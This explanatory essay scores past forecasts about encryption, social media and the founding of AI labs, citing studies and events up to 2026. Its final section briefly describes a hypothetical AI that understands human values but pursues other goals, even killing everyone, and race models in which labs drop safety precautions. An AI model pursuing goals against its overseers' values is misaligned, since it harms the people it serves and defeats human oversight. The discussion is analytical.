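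Wiretap figures don't include phones that police have seized and can't unlock. Motherboard pointed this out after the FBI tried to make Apple help open an attacker's iPhone following the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. The FBI eventually paid an outside company to open it. The FBI's numbers on locked phones were unreliable. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, admitted in The Intercept's *FBI keeps telling purely theoretical encryption horror stories* (2015) that "we've done a really bad job collecting empirical data."

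The FBI later said that it had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the 2017 financial year, and its director, Christopher Wray, repeatedly used the figure to argue for better access. In May 2018 the Washington Post reported that the FBI had counted many devices more than once because it drew on three separate databases. The true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. A thousand locked phones may still hold important evidence, but nobody has published how many investigations failed because of them.

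### Child protection

The best evidence that encryption helps criminals concerns child sexual abuse. Online services compare the pictures people send with a list of known abuse images and report matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that passes the reports to police. A company can't do this on its own computers if end-to-end encryption hides the pictures from it.

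In December 2023 Meta began to turn on end-to-end encryption for everyone on Messenger. Reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall was because companies began to combine reports about the same event, but the centre also blamed encryption for millions of missing reports. The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of children in danger, since many are about copies of the same old pictures. But some reports lead police to an abuser they would not otherwise have found. Wiretaps can't replace these reports, because police have to know whom to tap.

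In 2021 Apple proposed checking pictures on users' phones against a list of known child abuse images before the pictures were encrypted and stored online. Security researchers objected that a government could add other material to the list, such as political images, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year. Companies can still act on complaints from users and on suspicious behaviour, such as an adult contacting many children they don't know, but those methods will miss people who share pictures privately.

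### Crimes that encryption prevents

The crimes that encryption prevents are harder to count, because a failed attempt to read a message often leaves no trace. One case gives some idea of what encryption can prevent. In 2010, Facebook and many other sites encrypted the page where people typed their passwords but not the pages they visited afterwards. That year, a programmer released Firesheep, a free tool that let anyone in a café take over the accounts of other people on the same wireless network. The big sites soon encrypted every page, and the attack stopped working on them.

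A 2018 study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, estimated that the AES encryption standard had brought the economy $250 billion in benefits over twenty years. NIST had an interest in a high figure because it had created the standard, and the study did not measure crimes.

Encryption can also make people careless. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker compared American hospitals that did and didn't use encryption software. They found that hospitals with the software had no fewer publicised data losses, and had more losses through stolen or missing computers and dishonest staff. This looks like risk compensation, although a lost computer does much less harm if nobody can read its data.

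The National Research Council's judgement still seems right for encryption as a whole. Without encryption, anyone who could tap a cable or a wireless network could steal passwords and card numbers, and online banking would hardly be possible. It is much less clear how end-to-end encryption affects crime compared with encryption that police can get past, and the answer depends on how dangerous built-in access would be.

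### When others use the access

In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders used the tapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about a hundred mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone hadn't bought the tapping option, but the functions were in the network's software, and the intruders switched them on.

A much larger case involved American phone companies, which a 1994 law required to build their networks so that police could tap calls. In 1997 Freeh cited Congress's boldness in passing that law as an example to follow on encryption. In late 2024 American officials revealed that Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine of the country's telecommunications companies. The hackers took records of the calls and messages of more than a million people, mostly around Washington, and listened to some politicians' conversations. They also reached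 systems that companies used for court-ordered wiretaps, so China could have learned which of its spies the FBI was watching.

In December 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, advised senior officials and politicians to communicate only with end-to-end encryption, the kind that Freeh had warned against. An FBI official also recommended encryption, but preferred "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for systems that a company can still unlock for a court.

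The Salt Typhoon hack supports the cryptographers' warning but doesn't test it directly, because the phone companies had no store of spare keys. The hackers got in through badly protected network equipment and could have stolen many of the call records even if nobody had built the wiretap systems. End-to-end encryption would have protected what people said, but not the record of whom they called.

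Governments never introduced key escrow on a large scale, so the cryptographers' prediction counts as "averted". Even if they had, its benefits and harms would have been hard to compare, because the benefits would have come every year and the worst harm rarely. Nobody knows how likely someone would have been to steal the keys, but suppose the chance was 1 percent a year and key escrow gave American police 1,600 more arrests a year. Key escrow would then make people safer only if one theft did less harm than 160,000 arrests prevented.

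### The weaknesses that AI found

Both sides of the old debate assumed that strong encryption would stay strong. In July 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that neither attack affected any system in use. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, so publishing that attack probably made people safer.

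On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and its competitor OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the government and were keeping their methods secret. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

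The NSA had called for a faster switch three days earlier. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that mixed messages from the government and companies left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the danger was. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) concluded that nobody had "cracked" encryption as far as outsiders could tell. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

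The NSA had tried to slow the research before its public warning. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the agency's request. They said Google had largely stopped in November, and one said Anthropic had paused in October. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and first access to any important finding. VandeHei was less sure that every company had paused. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results and use them to break encryption.

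The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supported careful disclosure but not slower research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argued that encryption becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. A Reuters source said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the government was right to decide how such work was done and who saw the results.

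The dispute involves three decisions: whether to look for weaknesses, whether to announce that they exist, and whether to publish how to exploit them. Suppose that, without a warning, the world would take six years to replace a weak cipher, and a hostile government would discover the weakness on its own after four. It could then read new messages for two years. If companies find the weakness now and announce it without the method, and the warning cuts the replacement time to three years, the government can't read any new messages. If they also publish the method, it can read new messages for three years.

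But if the hostile government would have needed ten years to find the weakness itself, and instead steals it from an American company after one, it can then read messages for two years. Without the research, it would have found the weakness too late to use it. Continuing the research is therefore easiest to justify if rivals would soon make the same discoveries, and a pause is easiest to justify if they wouldn't and the companies can't keep secrets. Theft also does more damage than the example suggests, because spies can store encrypted messages today and read them once they know how, even if the senders have since switched to a better cipher.

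Secrecy makes the findings harder to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) observed that anyone could confirm the attack on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version, while the smaller improvement against AES needed careful work by experts. Outsiders can do neither for a method they haven't seen. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) argued that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and pointed out that a mathematical breakthrough doesn't necessarily break a working system. People make similar arguments about publishing AI models.

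It is too early to tell who is right. If criminals or spies exploit one of these weaknesses before most systems have switched, investigators may be able to find out whether they stole it or discovered it themselves. If nothing happens, the outcome will be as hard to interpret as the lack of serious computer failures at the start of 2000.

### The predictions scored

The NSA has not published its reasons for the pause, so the table doesn't assign it a way of reasoning.

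| Date | Forecaster | Predicted direction | Way of reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Denning | Systems that police can't tap: more dangerous | Single-mechanism | Mixed: criminals used them, but major crime did not rise |
| 1996 | National Research Council | Wider use of encryption: safer on balance | Multi-channel | Probably right |
| 1997 | Eleven cryptographers | Built-in access: more dangerous | Multi-channel | Averted |
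| 1997 | Freeh | Encryption without spare keys: more dangerous | Single-mechanism | Mixed: right about wiretaps, no sign of devastation |
| 2026 | NSA | Pausing AI research on cryptography: safer | Not published | Open |
| 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Finding weaknesses but withholding the methods: safer | Multi-channel | Open |
| 2026 | Goldwasser | Slowing the research: more dangerous | Multi-channel | Open |
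| 2026 | Soghoian | American restrictions: no gain in safety | Single-mechanism | Open |

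## Social media

Social media lets almost anyone address thousands of people at once, at very little cost. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and within a few years activists, officials and the company itself were predicting that such networks would make societies freer and less violent. The Elon University catalogue of predictions shows that many people had the same hopes for the internet in the early 1990s.

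### The hopeful forecasts

In October 2009 Facebook and a Stanford University laboratory ran a website that counted new friendships between people on opposite sides of a conflict. It showed 5,158 between Israelis and Palestinians in one day, and 7,339 between Indians and Pakistanis. Facebook said that by connecting people from diverse backgrounds "we can decrease world conflict in the short and long term" (Taipei Times, 2009). BJ Fogg, who directed the laboratory, was confident that many kinds of innovation could bring "substantial global peace" within 30 years.

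The friendship counts were weak evidence. Zuckerman (2010) pointed out in *Counting international connections on Facebook* that many of the Israelis counted might be of Palestinian origin and befriending other Palestinians across the border. Later counts also conflicted. The Stanford Peace Innovation Lab's *peace.facebook.com case study* reported a tenfold rise in daily Israeli-Palestinian friendships since 2012, but conference notes on snurb.info (2017) called the data "highly dubious" and described a substantial fall between June 2013 and February 2015.

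Before Facebook first sold shares to the public, its founder Mark Zuckerberg wrote to investors (*Facebook IPO*, 2012) that sharing would expose people to more diverse perspectives and make officials more accountable. He expected governments to become more responsive as people's voices grew "in number and volume", but did not discuss what governments might do to suppress those voices.

In *Liberation Technology* (2010), the political scientist Larry Diamond described how, after a young migrant died from a beating in custody in China in 2003, online outrage led the government to close more than 800 detention centres. Diamond thought an independent online newspaper had helped bring Malaysia closer to democracy than at any time in four decades. He wrote that the internet had given Iranians the knowledge and organisation that would "eventually bring down autocracy". But he also described censorship,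 surveillance, echo chambers and hate-mongering, and recalled that people had once expected the telegraph to bring peace.

Clay Shirky, who taught new media at New York University, argued in *The Political Power of Social Media* (2011) that social media would help more by letting people talk to each other than by letting them read foreign news. Many people may know that officials are corrupt, but they can act together only once each of them knows that the others know it too. In 2001, more than a million Filipinos gathered within days, partly through forwarded text messages, and forced out their president.

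Shirky expected governments to fight back, but thought this would also hurt them, because banning a popular service angers people who only wanted to share pictures of cats, and a long shutdown harms the economy. He therefore predicted slow gains over years and decades, with the slowest progress in the most authoritarian countries.

### The doubts

In *Small Change* (2010), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell argued that online networks were unsuited to dangerous protest. He relied on a study of volunteers who had signed up to register black voters in Mississippi in 1964. Those who went were no more committed to the cause than those who dropped out, but they were far more likely to have close friends who were going. Facebook, he argued, mostly connects acquaintances, and the 1.28 million members of its largest page about the killings in Darfur had given an average of nine cents each. He also argued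 that a movement needs leaders who can set a strategy, which a loose network lacks. Shirky replied that half-hearted people can't improve the world by clicking, but committed people can still use the same tools.

Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian writer, spent two years on Western-funded internet projects in the former Soviet Union and concluded that they sometimes hurt the people they were meant to help. In *How dictators watch us on the web*, Morozov (2009) described young Belarusians who used a blogging site to organize silent protests at which they ate ice cream. The police read the same site, often arrived first, and used the protesters' photographs to identify them. Morozov expected entertainment to draw most people away from politics, and warned that power taken from a regime often went to groups "nastier than the regime". In Russia, far-right activists were already mapping where ethnic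 minorities lived.

In *The Net Delusion* (Morozov and Myers, 2011), a public talk on his book of the same name, Morozov added that governments would not have to choose between censorship and economic growth. They could use people's online friends and reading habits to decide whom to censor, blocking human rights activists while leaving investment bankers alone. Some publicity for the book called the regimes in Tehran and Beijing the web's greatest beneficiaries. The Internet Governance Project's *What is Evgeny Morozov trying to prove* (2011) rejected that as a false summary. Zuckerman (2011), in *Morozov vs Tufekci at the US Naval Academy*, likewise understood him to be warning policymakers, not predicting that dictators were bound to win.

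| Channel | Hopeful forecasters | Doubters |
|---|---|---|
| Easier protest | Diamond, Shirky | Gladwell doubted it, Morozov partly accepted it |
| Exposure of abuses | Diamond, Shirky, Zuckerberg | Morozov, with doubts |
| Contact between hostile groups | Facebook | Not discussed |
| Surveillance and censorship | Diamond, Shirky | Morozov |
| Distraction from politics | Shirky, who thought it unimportant | Morozov |
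| Hate groups | Diamond | Morozov |
| Feeds that favour posts which provoke reactions | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Harm to young users' mental health | Not discussed | Not discussed |

Both sides mostly pictured social media as a meeting place or a telephone network. They largely overlooked that a company would choose what each person saw and would earn more if people kept looking. Morozov came closest to recognising this, since he saw that censors could also use Google's methods for personalising search results.

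### Protest

People in cities with many social media users may be younger, richer or angrier than people elsewhere, so a simple comparison of cities can't show whether the networks cause protest. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) addresses this problem by using chance differences in the early spread of VK, Russia's largest social network. Its founder, Pavel Durov, launched it in 2006 and first invited students at his own university in St Petersburg, whose friends and relatives at home then joined. Cities that sent more students there when Durov was studying still had more VK users in 2011, which was not true of cities that sent more students a few years earlier or later.

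In December 2011 Russians protested against fraud in a parliamentary election, and 133 of the 625 cities in the study had a demonstration on the first weekend. A 10 percent increase in a city's users of the social network VK raised the chance of a protest there by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested before the network existed, which suggests that cities with more VK users were not already more prone to protest.

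Shirky seems to have been right that social media worked by helping people organise. Cities with more VK users gave the government more votes, so the network had not spread hostility to the government. Protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud on both. Gladwell had underestimated how much acquaintances could help each other organise.

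Morozov has a better case on the protests' results. Vladimir Putin won the presidency three months after they began. In 2014 Durov left Russia, saying he had refused to give the security service data on Ukrainian protesters, and VK came under the control of businessmen close to the Kremlin. In 2025 Russia required sellers to install Max, a state-backed messenger, on new phones. Morozov had warned in 2011 that governments would promote domestic services because they could control them more easily. *Social media and protest participation* (2023), a later summary by the same three economists, cautions that the effect might be smaller where officials were ready, because the 2011 protests had taken the government by surprise.

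The political scientist Erica Chenoweth has counted campaigns around the world that tried to overthrow a government or win independence. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 percent after 2010. Average peak participation also fell from 2.7 to 1.3 percent of the population. Chenoweth suggested that movements relied too much on street demonstrations, which are easy to organise online, and too little on strikes and long preparation. Governments had also learned to respond.

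A falling success rate doesn't prove that social media weakened protest. Suppose ten well-prepared campaigns each have a 60 percent chance of success, and easier organising adds ten weak ones with a 10 percent chance each. The success rate falls from 60 to 35 percent, but the expected number of successes rises from six to seven. But some very large movements have also failed. In 2020 hundreds of thousands of Belarusians protested against a rigged election, many of them following channels on the messaging app Telegram. The authorities later jailed people for subscribing to such channels.

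Evidence on whether online activism replaces offline activism is limited. *Casual Social Media Use among the Youth* (2023) found that casual use had no direct effect on offline political activity, but had an indirect effect through online participation. The paper presents this as strong evidence against arguments like Gladwell's. That seems too confident, because people who take part in politics online may differ in other ways from those who don't.

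Two recent cases show how differently governments' responses can turn out. In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms, and young people already angry about corruption protested in the streets. More than 70 people died, the prime minister resigned within days, and protesters debated his replacement on the chat service Discord. These events fit Shirky's theory well. In January 2026 the Iranian government cut off almost all internet access while its forces killed thousands of protesters. The killings are a reason to take seriously a question Shirky raised in a 2010 debate, *Digital Power and Its Discontents* (Morozov and Shirky), about whether a more engaged public would make governments "more brutal rather than more open to change".

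### Information and censorship

The strongest evidence that the internet exposes bad government comes from the spread of fast mobile connections. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined coverage maps with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries. As coverage spread, people's approval of their government fell, and they became better at recognising corruption. This happened only where the government did not censor the internet. In Europe, the spread of coverage also shifted votes from governing parties to populists.

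Diamond and Zuckerberg correctly predicted that connected citizens would learn more about their rulers, though censorship could prevent this, as Morozov argued. Few of the hopeful forecasters expected voters in established democracies to respond to what they learned by turning to parties that often attacked courts and the press.

A good experiment has also tested Morozov's claim about distraction. He had pointed out that East Germans who could watch Western television were less politically active than those who couldn't, and that they preferred American soap operas to news. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free software that bypassed China's censorship. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news sites, so a lack of interest can protect a regime as effectively as a firewall. But when the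 researchers also encouraged some students to visit such sites for a few months, those students kept reading them afterwards and became more critical of the government.

Governments have mostly tightened their control over the internet. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, reported in November 2025 that global internet freedom had declined for the fifteenth year in a row. Its broader measure of freedom has been falling since 2006, when hardly anyone outside rich countries used Facebook, so social media can't have started that decline.

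### Hatred and violence

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) studied 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and early 2017. They measured how many people in each of 4,466 municipalities used the Facebook page of the anti-immigration party Alternative for Germany, and how often posts on the page mentioned refugees each week. When such posts became more common, attacks rose more in the municipalities where more people used the page.

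News events, such as an assault by a refugee, might have caused both the angry posts and the revenge attacks in the same towns. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at weeks when a local internet connection or Facebook itself had failed. During those outages, the difference in attacks between places with many and few Facebook users disappeared. This is good evidence that Facebook helped spread some of the violence, but not that it caused most of it. Their data can't show whether Facebook prevented other violence, for example by helping volunteers who welcomed refugees.

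VK's effect on hate crime can be compared directly with its effect on protest. *Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) used the same accident of Durov's student years to study ethnic hate crimes in Russia. VK increased these crimes only in cities where nationalists had been strong before it existed. The effect was larger for crimes with several attackers, which take some organising. Easier coordination thus helped racists form gangs, as Morozov had feared, as well as helping democrats demonstrate. Something similar seems to have happened in Spain in July 2025, when far-right groups used Telegram to call for attacks on North African migrants in the town of Torre-Pacheco, and several nights of violence followed.

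The worst violence linked to social media was in Myanmar. From August 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. In its 2018 report, the mission called Facebook a useful instrument for spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet, and judged the company's response "slow and ineffective". Facebook later accepted that it had not done enough. The New York Times reported that military officers had secretly run popular pages, some disguised as pop stars' fan pages, to spread false stories about Muslims.

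Facebook probably made hatred of the Rohingya more widespread and the killing easier to justify, but nobody knows how many people would have died without it. Myanmar's army had expelled about 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and 250,000 in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed. The UN mission asked for an independent study of how far online posts had led to violence.

Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) also tested friendly contact on a small scale in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*. They paid Bosnians to leave Facebook for a week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left thought slightly worse of other ethnic groups than those who stayed did. This was mainly true of people who met few members of those groups offline, which fits Facebook's 2009 claim about friendly contact. But a repetition in Cyprus found no overall effect,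 and a slight improvement in attitudes does not show that Facebook can prevent a war.

### Polarisation and knowledge

Many people blame social media for hostility between political camps. The most direct test is to pay randomly chosen users to leave. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this with American Facebook users for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Leaving reduced users' knowledge of the news by 0.19 standard deviations and the polarisation of their views on political issues by 0.16, but it did not significantly reduce their dislike of the other party. It also made them slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.

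In a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, about 35,000 users left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks or, as a comparison, for one week. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found no significant effect on polarisation. Leaving Facebook again reduced people's knowledge of the news, though it may also have made them less likely to believe false stories.

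*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that the typical American user got about half of what they saw from like-minded sources and only 15 percent from people or pages on the other side politically. This counts against Zuckerberg's claim about diverse perspectives, although people's offline friends may be no more varied. For three months the researchers cut the like-minded content by about a third for some users, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. In a parallel study, showing posts in chronological order instead of Facebook's ranked order made no difference to polarisation either.

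Meta, which owns both platforms, paid for the research and made the changes, though the outside academics took no money from it and had the final say over the papers. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that these measures left less misinformation than usual in the ordinary feed used for comparison, which could have hidden some of the harm.

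Newer studies of X, formerly Twitter, suggest that the ranking of posts can affect political attitudes. In an experiment published in *Science* in November 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as American attitudes had shifted in three years. Seeing more of them had the opposite effect.

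*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) may explain why the earlier experiments found so little. Switching users from a chronological feed to X's ranked feed moved some of their opinions to the right over seven weeks, but switching the ranked feed off for other users did not move their opinions back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If that is typical, experiments that remove a technology after years of use will underestimate its effects. Even so, this study found no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

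These are all experiments on individuals. If social media changes which politicians succeed or what newspapers cover, it affects everyone, including the people paid to log off. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that a few weeks of Facebook make an ordinary user much more partisan, but they provide little evidence about slower effects on a whole country.

### Different signs in different countries

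*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) covers 496 articles. Digital media use was associated with more political participation and better access to information, especially in autocracies and new democracies. It was also associated with lower trust in institutions, more support for populists and more polarisation, especially in established democracies.

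There are good reasons to expect social media to have different effects in autocracies and democracies. When the government controls television, people can learn things from an uncensored website that they could not learn otherwise, but people with a free press already have most of that information, and social media competes for their attention with material that may be worse. Parties, unions and newspapers can already organise people in a democracy, so easier coordination is more useful to groups whose members were previously too few or too extreme to find each other.

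The split may be less clear than it looks, because most of the articles report correlations, and researchers often study protest in autocracies but polarisation in the United States. Democracy may also benefit when people trust their government less because they have found out that it is corrupt, as in the study of mobile internet.

The effects also change over time. Russian officials were unprepared in 2011 but prepared ten years later, and platforms have repeatedly changed how they rank posts and how much they remove. Malaysia's ruling coalition lost power in 2018 for the first time since independence, much as Diamond had hoped. But a forecaster using the same argument for both countries could easily have been right about Malaysia in 2018 and wrong about Myanmar in 2017.

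A single worldwide verdict therefore depends on whether one gives equal weight to each country or to each person. Suppose social media improves life by 2 units for each person in an autocracy of 10 million people, and worsens it by 1 unit for each person in a democracy of 100 million. The average across the two countries is a gain of 0.5 units, but the average across all their people is a loss of about 0.7. Forecasters who predicted that social media would make "the world" freer rarely said which average they meant.

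### Young people

Hardly anyone in the debate of 2009 to 2012 asked what social media would do to children. *The Anxious Generation* (2024), by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, makes the best-known case that it harms them. In American government surveys, the share of high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36 percent in 2011 to 57 percent in 2021, as smartphones and social media became part of daily life. Haidt named several causes, including lost sleep, less time with friends, constant interruption and addictive design. He proposed keeping children off social media until age 16.

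Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* that the evidence did not support him. Most studies had found small or mixed associations, and some suggested that unhappiness leads teenagers to go online more, rather than the reverse. She worried that focusing on phones would distract people from other causes of distress, and noted that some isolated teenagers find support online.

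Better studies partly support both sides. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened after it arrived, and the effect was about a fifth as large as that of losing a job. But these were college students using an early version of Facebook, so the result may not apply to 13-year-olds using TikTok. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in which people reduced their social media use and found no reliable benefit. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that the shortest experiments mostly measured withdrawal, and that the longer ones did show an improvement.

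Haidt also argues that such experiments miss the main harm. A teenager who gives up Instagram alone may feel left out, while a whole class that gives it up may start meeting in person. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) offers some support. College students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if other students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. This shows that many users feel trapped, but not that leaving would improve their health.

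Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts, or risk fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. By mid-January 2026 the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.6 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had more than one account, and some of the accounts were probably inactive. In March the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported that many children under 16 still had accounts and raised concerns about how several of the largest platforms were complying.

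These early results measure compliance. They can't show whether children sleep better or feel less anxious, or whether some have moved to less supervised services. The regulator has commissioned a study that will follow several thousand young people for at least two years. Its results will be hard to interpret because the law took effect across Australia at once, leaving no comparable group of children without it. Researchers can compare Australians with children abroad, or those just under 16 with those just over, but the law also affects the older teenagers, who lose some of their online friends. If many children evade the limit, a disappointing result could mean either that social media was not the problem or that many children kept using it.

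### The predictions scored

| Date | Forecaster | Predicted direction | Way of reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Facebook | Connecting people across divides: safer | Single-mechanism | Mixed: some friendlier contact, but also organised hatred |
| 2009 and 2011 | Morozov | Internet in autocracies: more control, and stronger extremists | Multi-channel | Right about both, though uncensored internet also weakened governments |
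| 2010 | Diamond | Digital tools: freer in the long run | Multi-channel | Mixed: right about Malaysia, open on Iran |
| 2010 | Gladwell | Social media: little help to dangerous protest | Single-mechanism | Mixed: wrong about turnout, partly right about results |
| 2011 | Shirky | Social media: freer over decades, slowest in harsh autocracies | Multi-channel | Mixed: right about coordination, open on lasting gains |
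| 2012 | Zuckerberg | More sharing: more responsive government, more diverse views | Single-mechanism | Mixed: more exposure of corruption, little sign of the rest |
| 2024 | Haidt | Social media for children: more dangerous | Multi-channel | Open |
| 2024 | Odgers | Social media for children: no large harm shown | Multi-channel | Open |
| 2024 | Australian government | Age limit of 16: safer | Single-mechanism | Open |

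## Founding AI organisations to make AI safer

The founders of several AI laboratories gave a prediction about safety as a reason for starting them. They thought that somebody would build machines more capable than people in any case, and that the danger would be smaller if careful people built them first. Critics answered that each new laboratory would make the others hurry.

### Yudkowsky's reversal

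Eliezer Yudkowsky at first saw no need for caution about AI. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he began as a teenager in 1996, he argued that "our sole responsibility is to produce something smarter than we are" and that any later problems should be left to the smarter mind. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the creation of such a mind.

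He later reconstructed his reasoning in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). If real moral values exist, a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than any person) will discover and act on them. If none exist, no outcome is better than any other, so nothing is lost even if the AI kills everyone. By this reasoning, building the AI has positive expected value if there is any chance that real values exist, so the builder doesn't need to think about safety.

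The argument leaves out the possibility that an AI understands what people value but pursues something else. If this outcome has probability *n* and would cause a loss of *L*, the expected value becomes *m* × *V* − *n* × *L*, which can easily be negative. Yudkowsky had started to work on an AI's goals only as a fallback, in case the AI found no morality to discover. Through this work, he gradually became convinced that a machine pursues whatever goals its design gives it, however intelligent it is.

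By late 2002 Yudkowsky had concluded that he had to stop and admit "I don't know how to do this yet" (Yudkowsky 2008, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*). He still expected AI to become enormously powerful, but he no longer assumed that an intelligent AI would have good morals, so he now feared that power. The institute turned to safety research and in 2013 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2025 Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for an international halt.

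In 2008 he still hoped to build a safe AI himself once he knew how. The AI researcher Shane Legg replied under the same essay that building a safe AI would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that solved safety first was unlikely to win. Legg also thought anyone working on safety without a concrete design would miss important things. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, objected that there was no point in finishing sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome. Carl Shulman accepted that it could make sense to drop some precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but warned that people tend to use this argument in a biased way.

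Legg was right that the institute would not win, since it never built a powerful AI. But he seems to have been wrong to infer that its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. In their exchange, neither Legg nor Yudkowsky had mentioned that warnings about a technology can attract people to build it.

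### DeepMind

Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The company's stated aim was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease.

The case for building AI despite its dangers relied on having a lead over rivals. Hassabis said in a 2022 podcast that he had always imagined pausing as the technology approached human ability, so that researchers could analyse it in detail. That plan works only if no rival is close enough to overtake during the pause.

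In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI teams in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The fastest team wins, and its precautions determine the chance of disaster. Adding teams can increase the danger, because each has to drop more precautions to stay in front. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other's progress. These results depend on the assumption that precautions always slow a team down. If customers or staff prefer a careful company, precautions may slow it less than the model implies, or even help it.

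DeepMind soon lost some of its freedom to choose its own pace. When Google bought it in 2014, the founders reportedly secured an ethics board and a ban on military uses, but Google never said who sat on the board. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had rejected DeepMind's long campaign for more independence. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team to speed up their work, and in 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons. DeepMind has published a lot of safety research, but its founders can no longer decide alone whether to pause.

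### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders objected to the lead that DeepMind wanted. In a May 2015 email that later became evidence in a lawsuit, Altman told Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI's founding announcement that December said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". As a nonprofit, OpenAI would also not need to make money.

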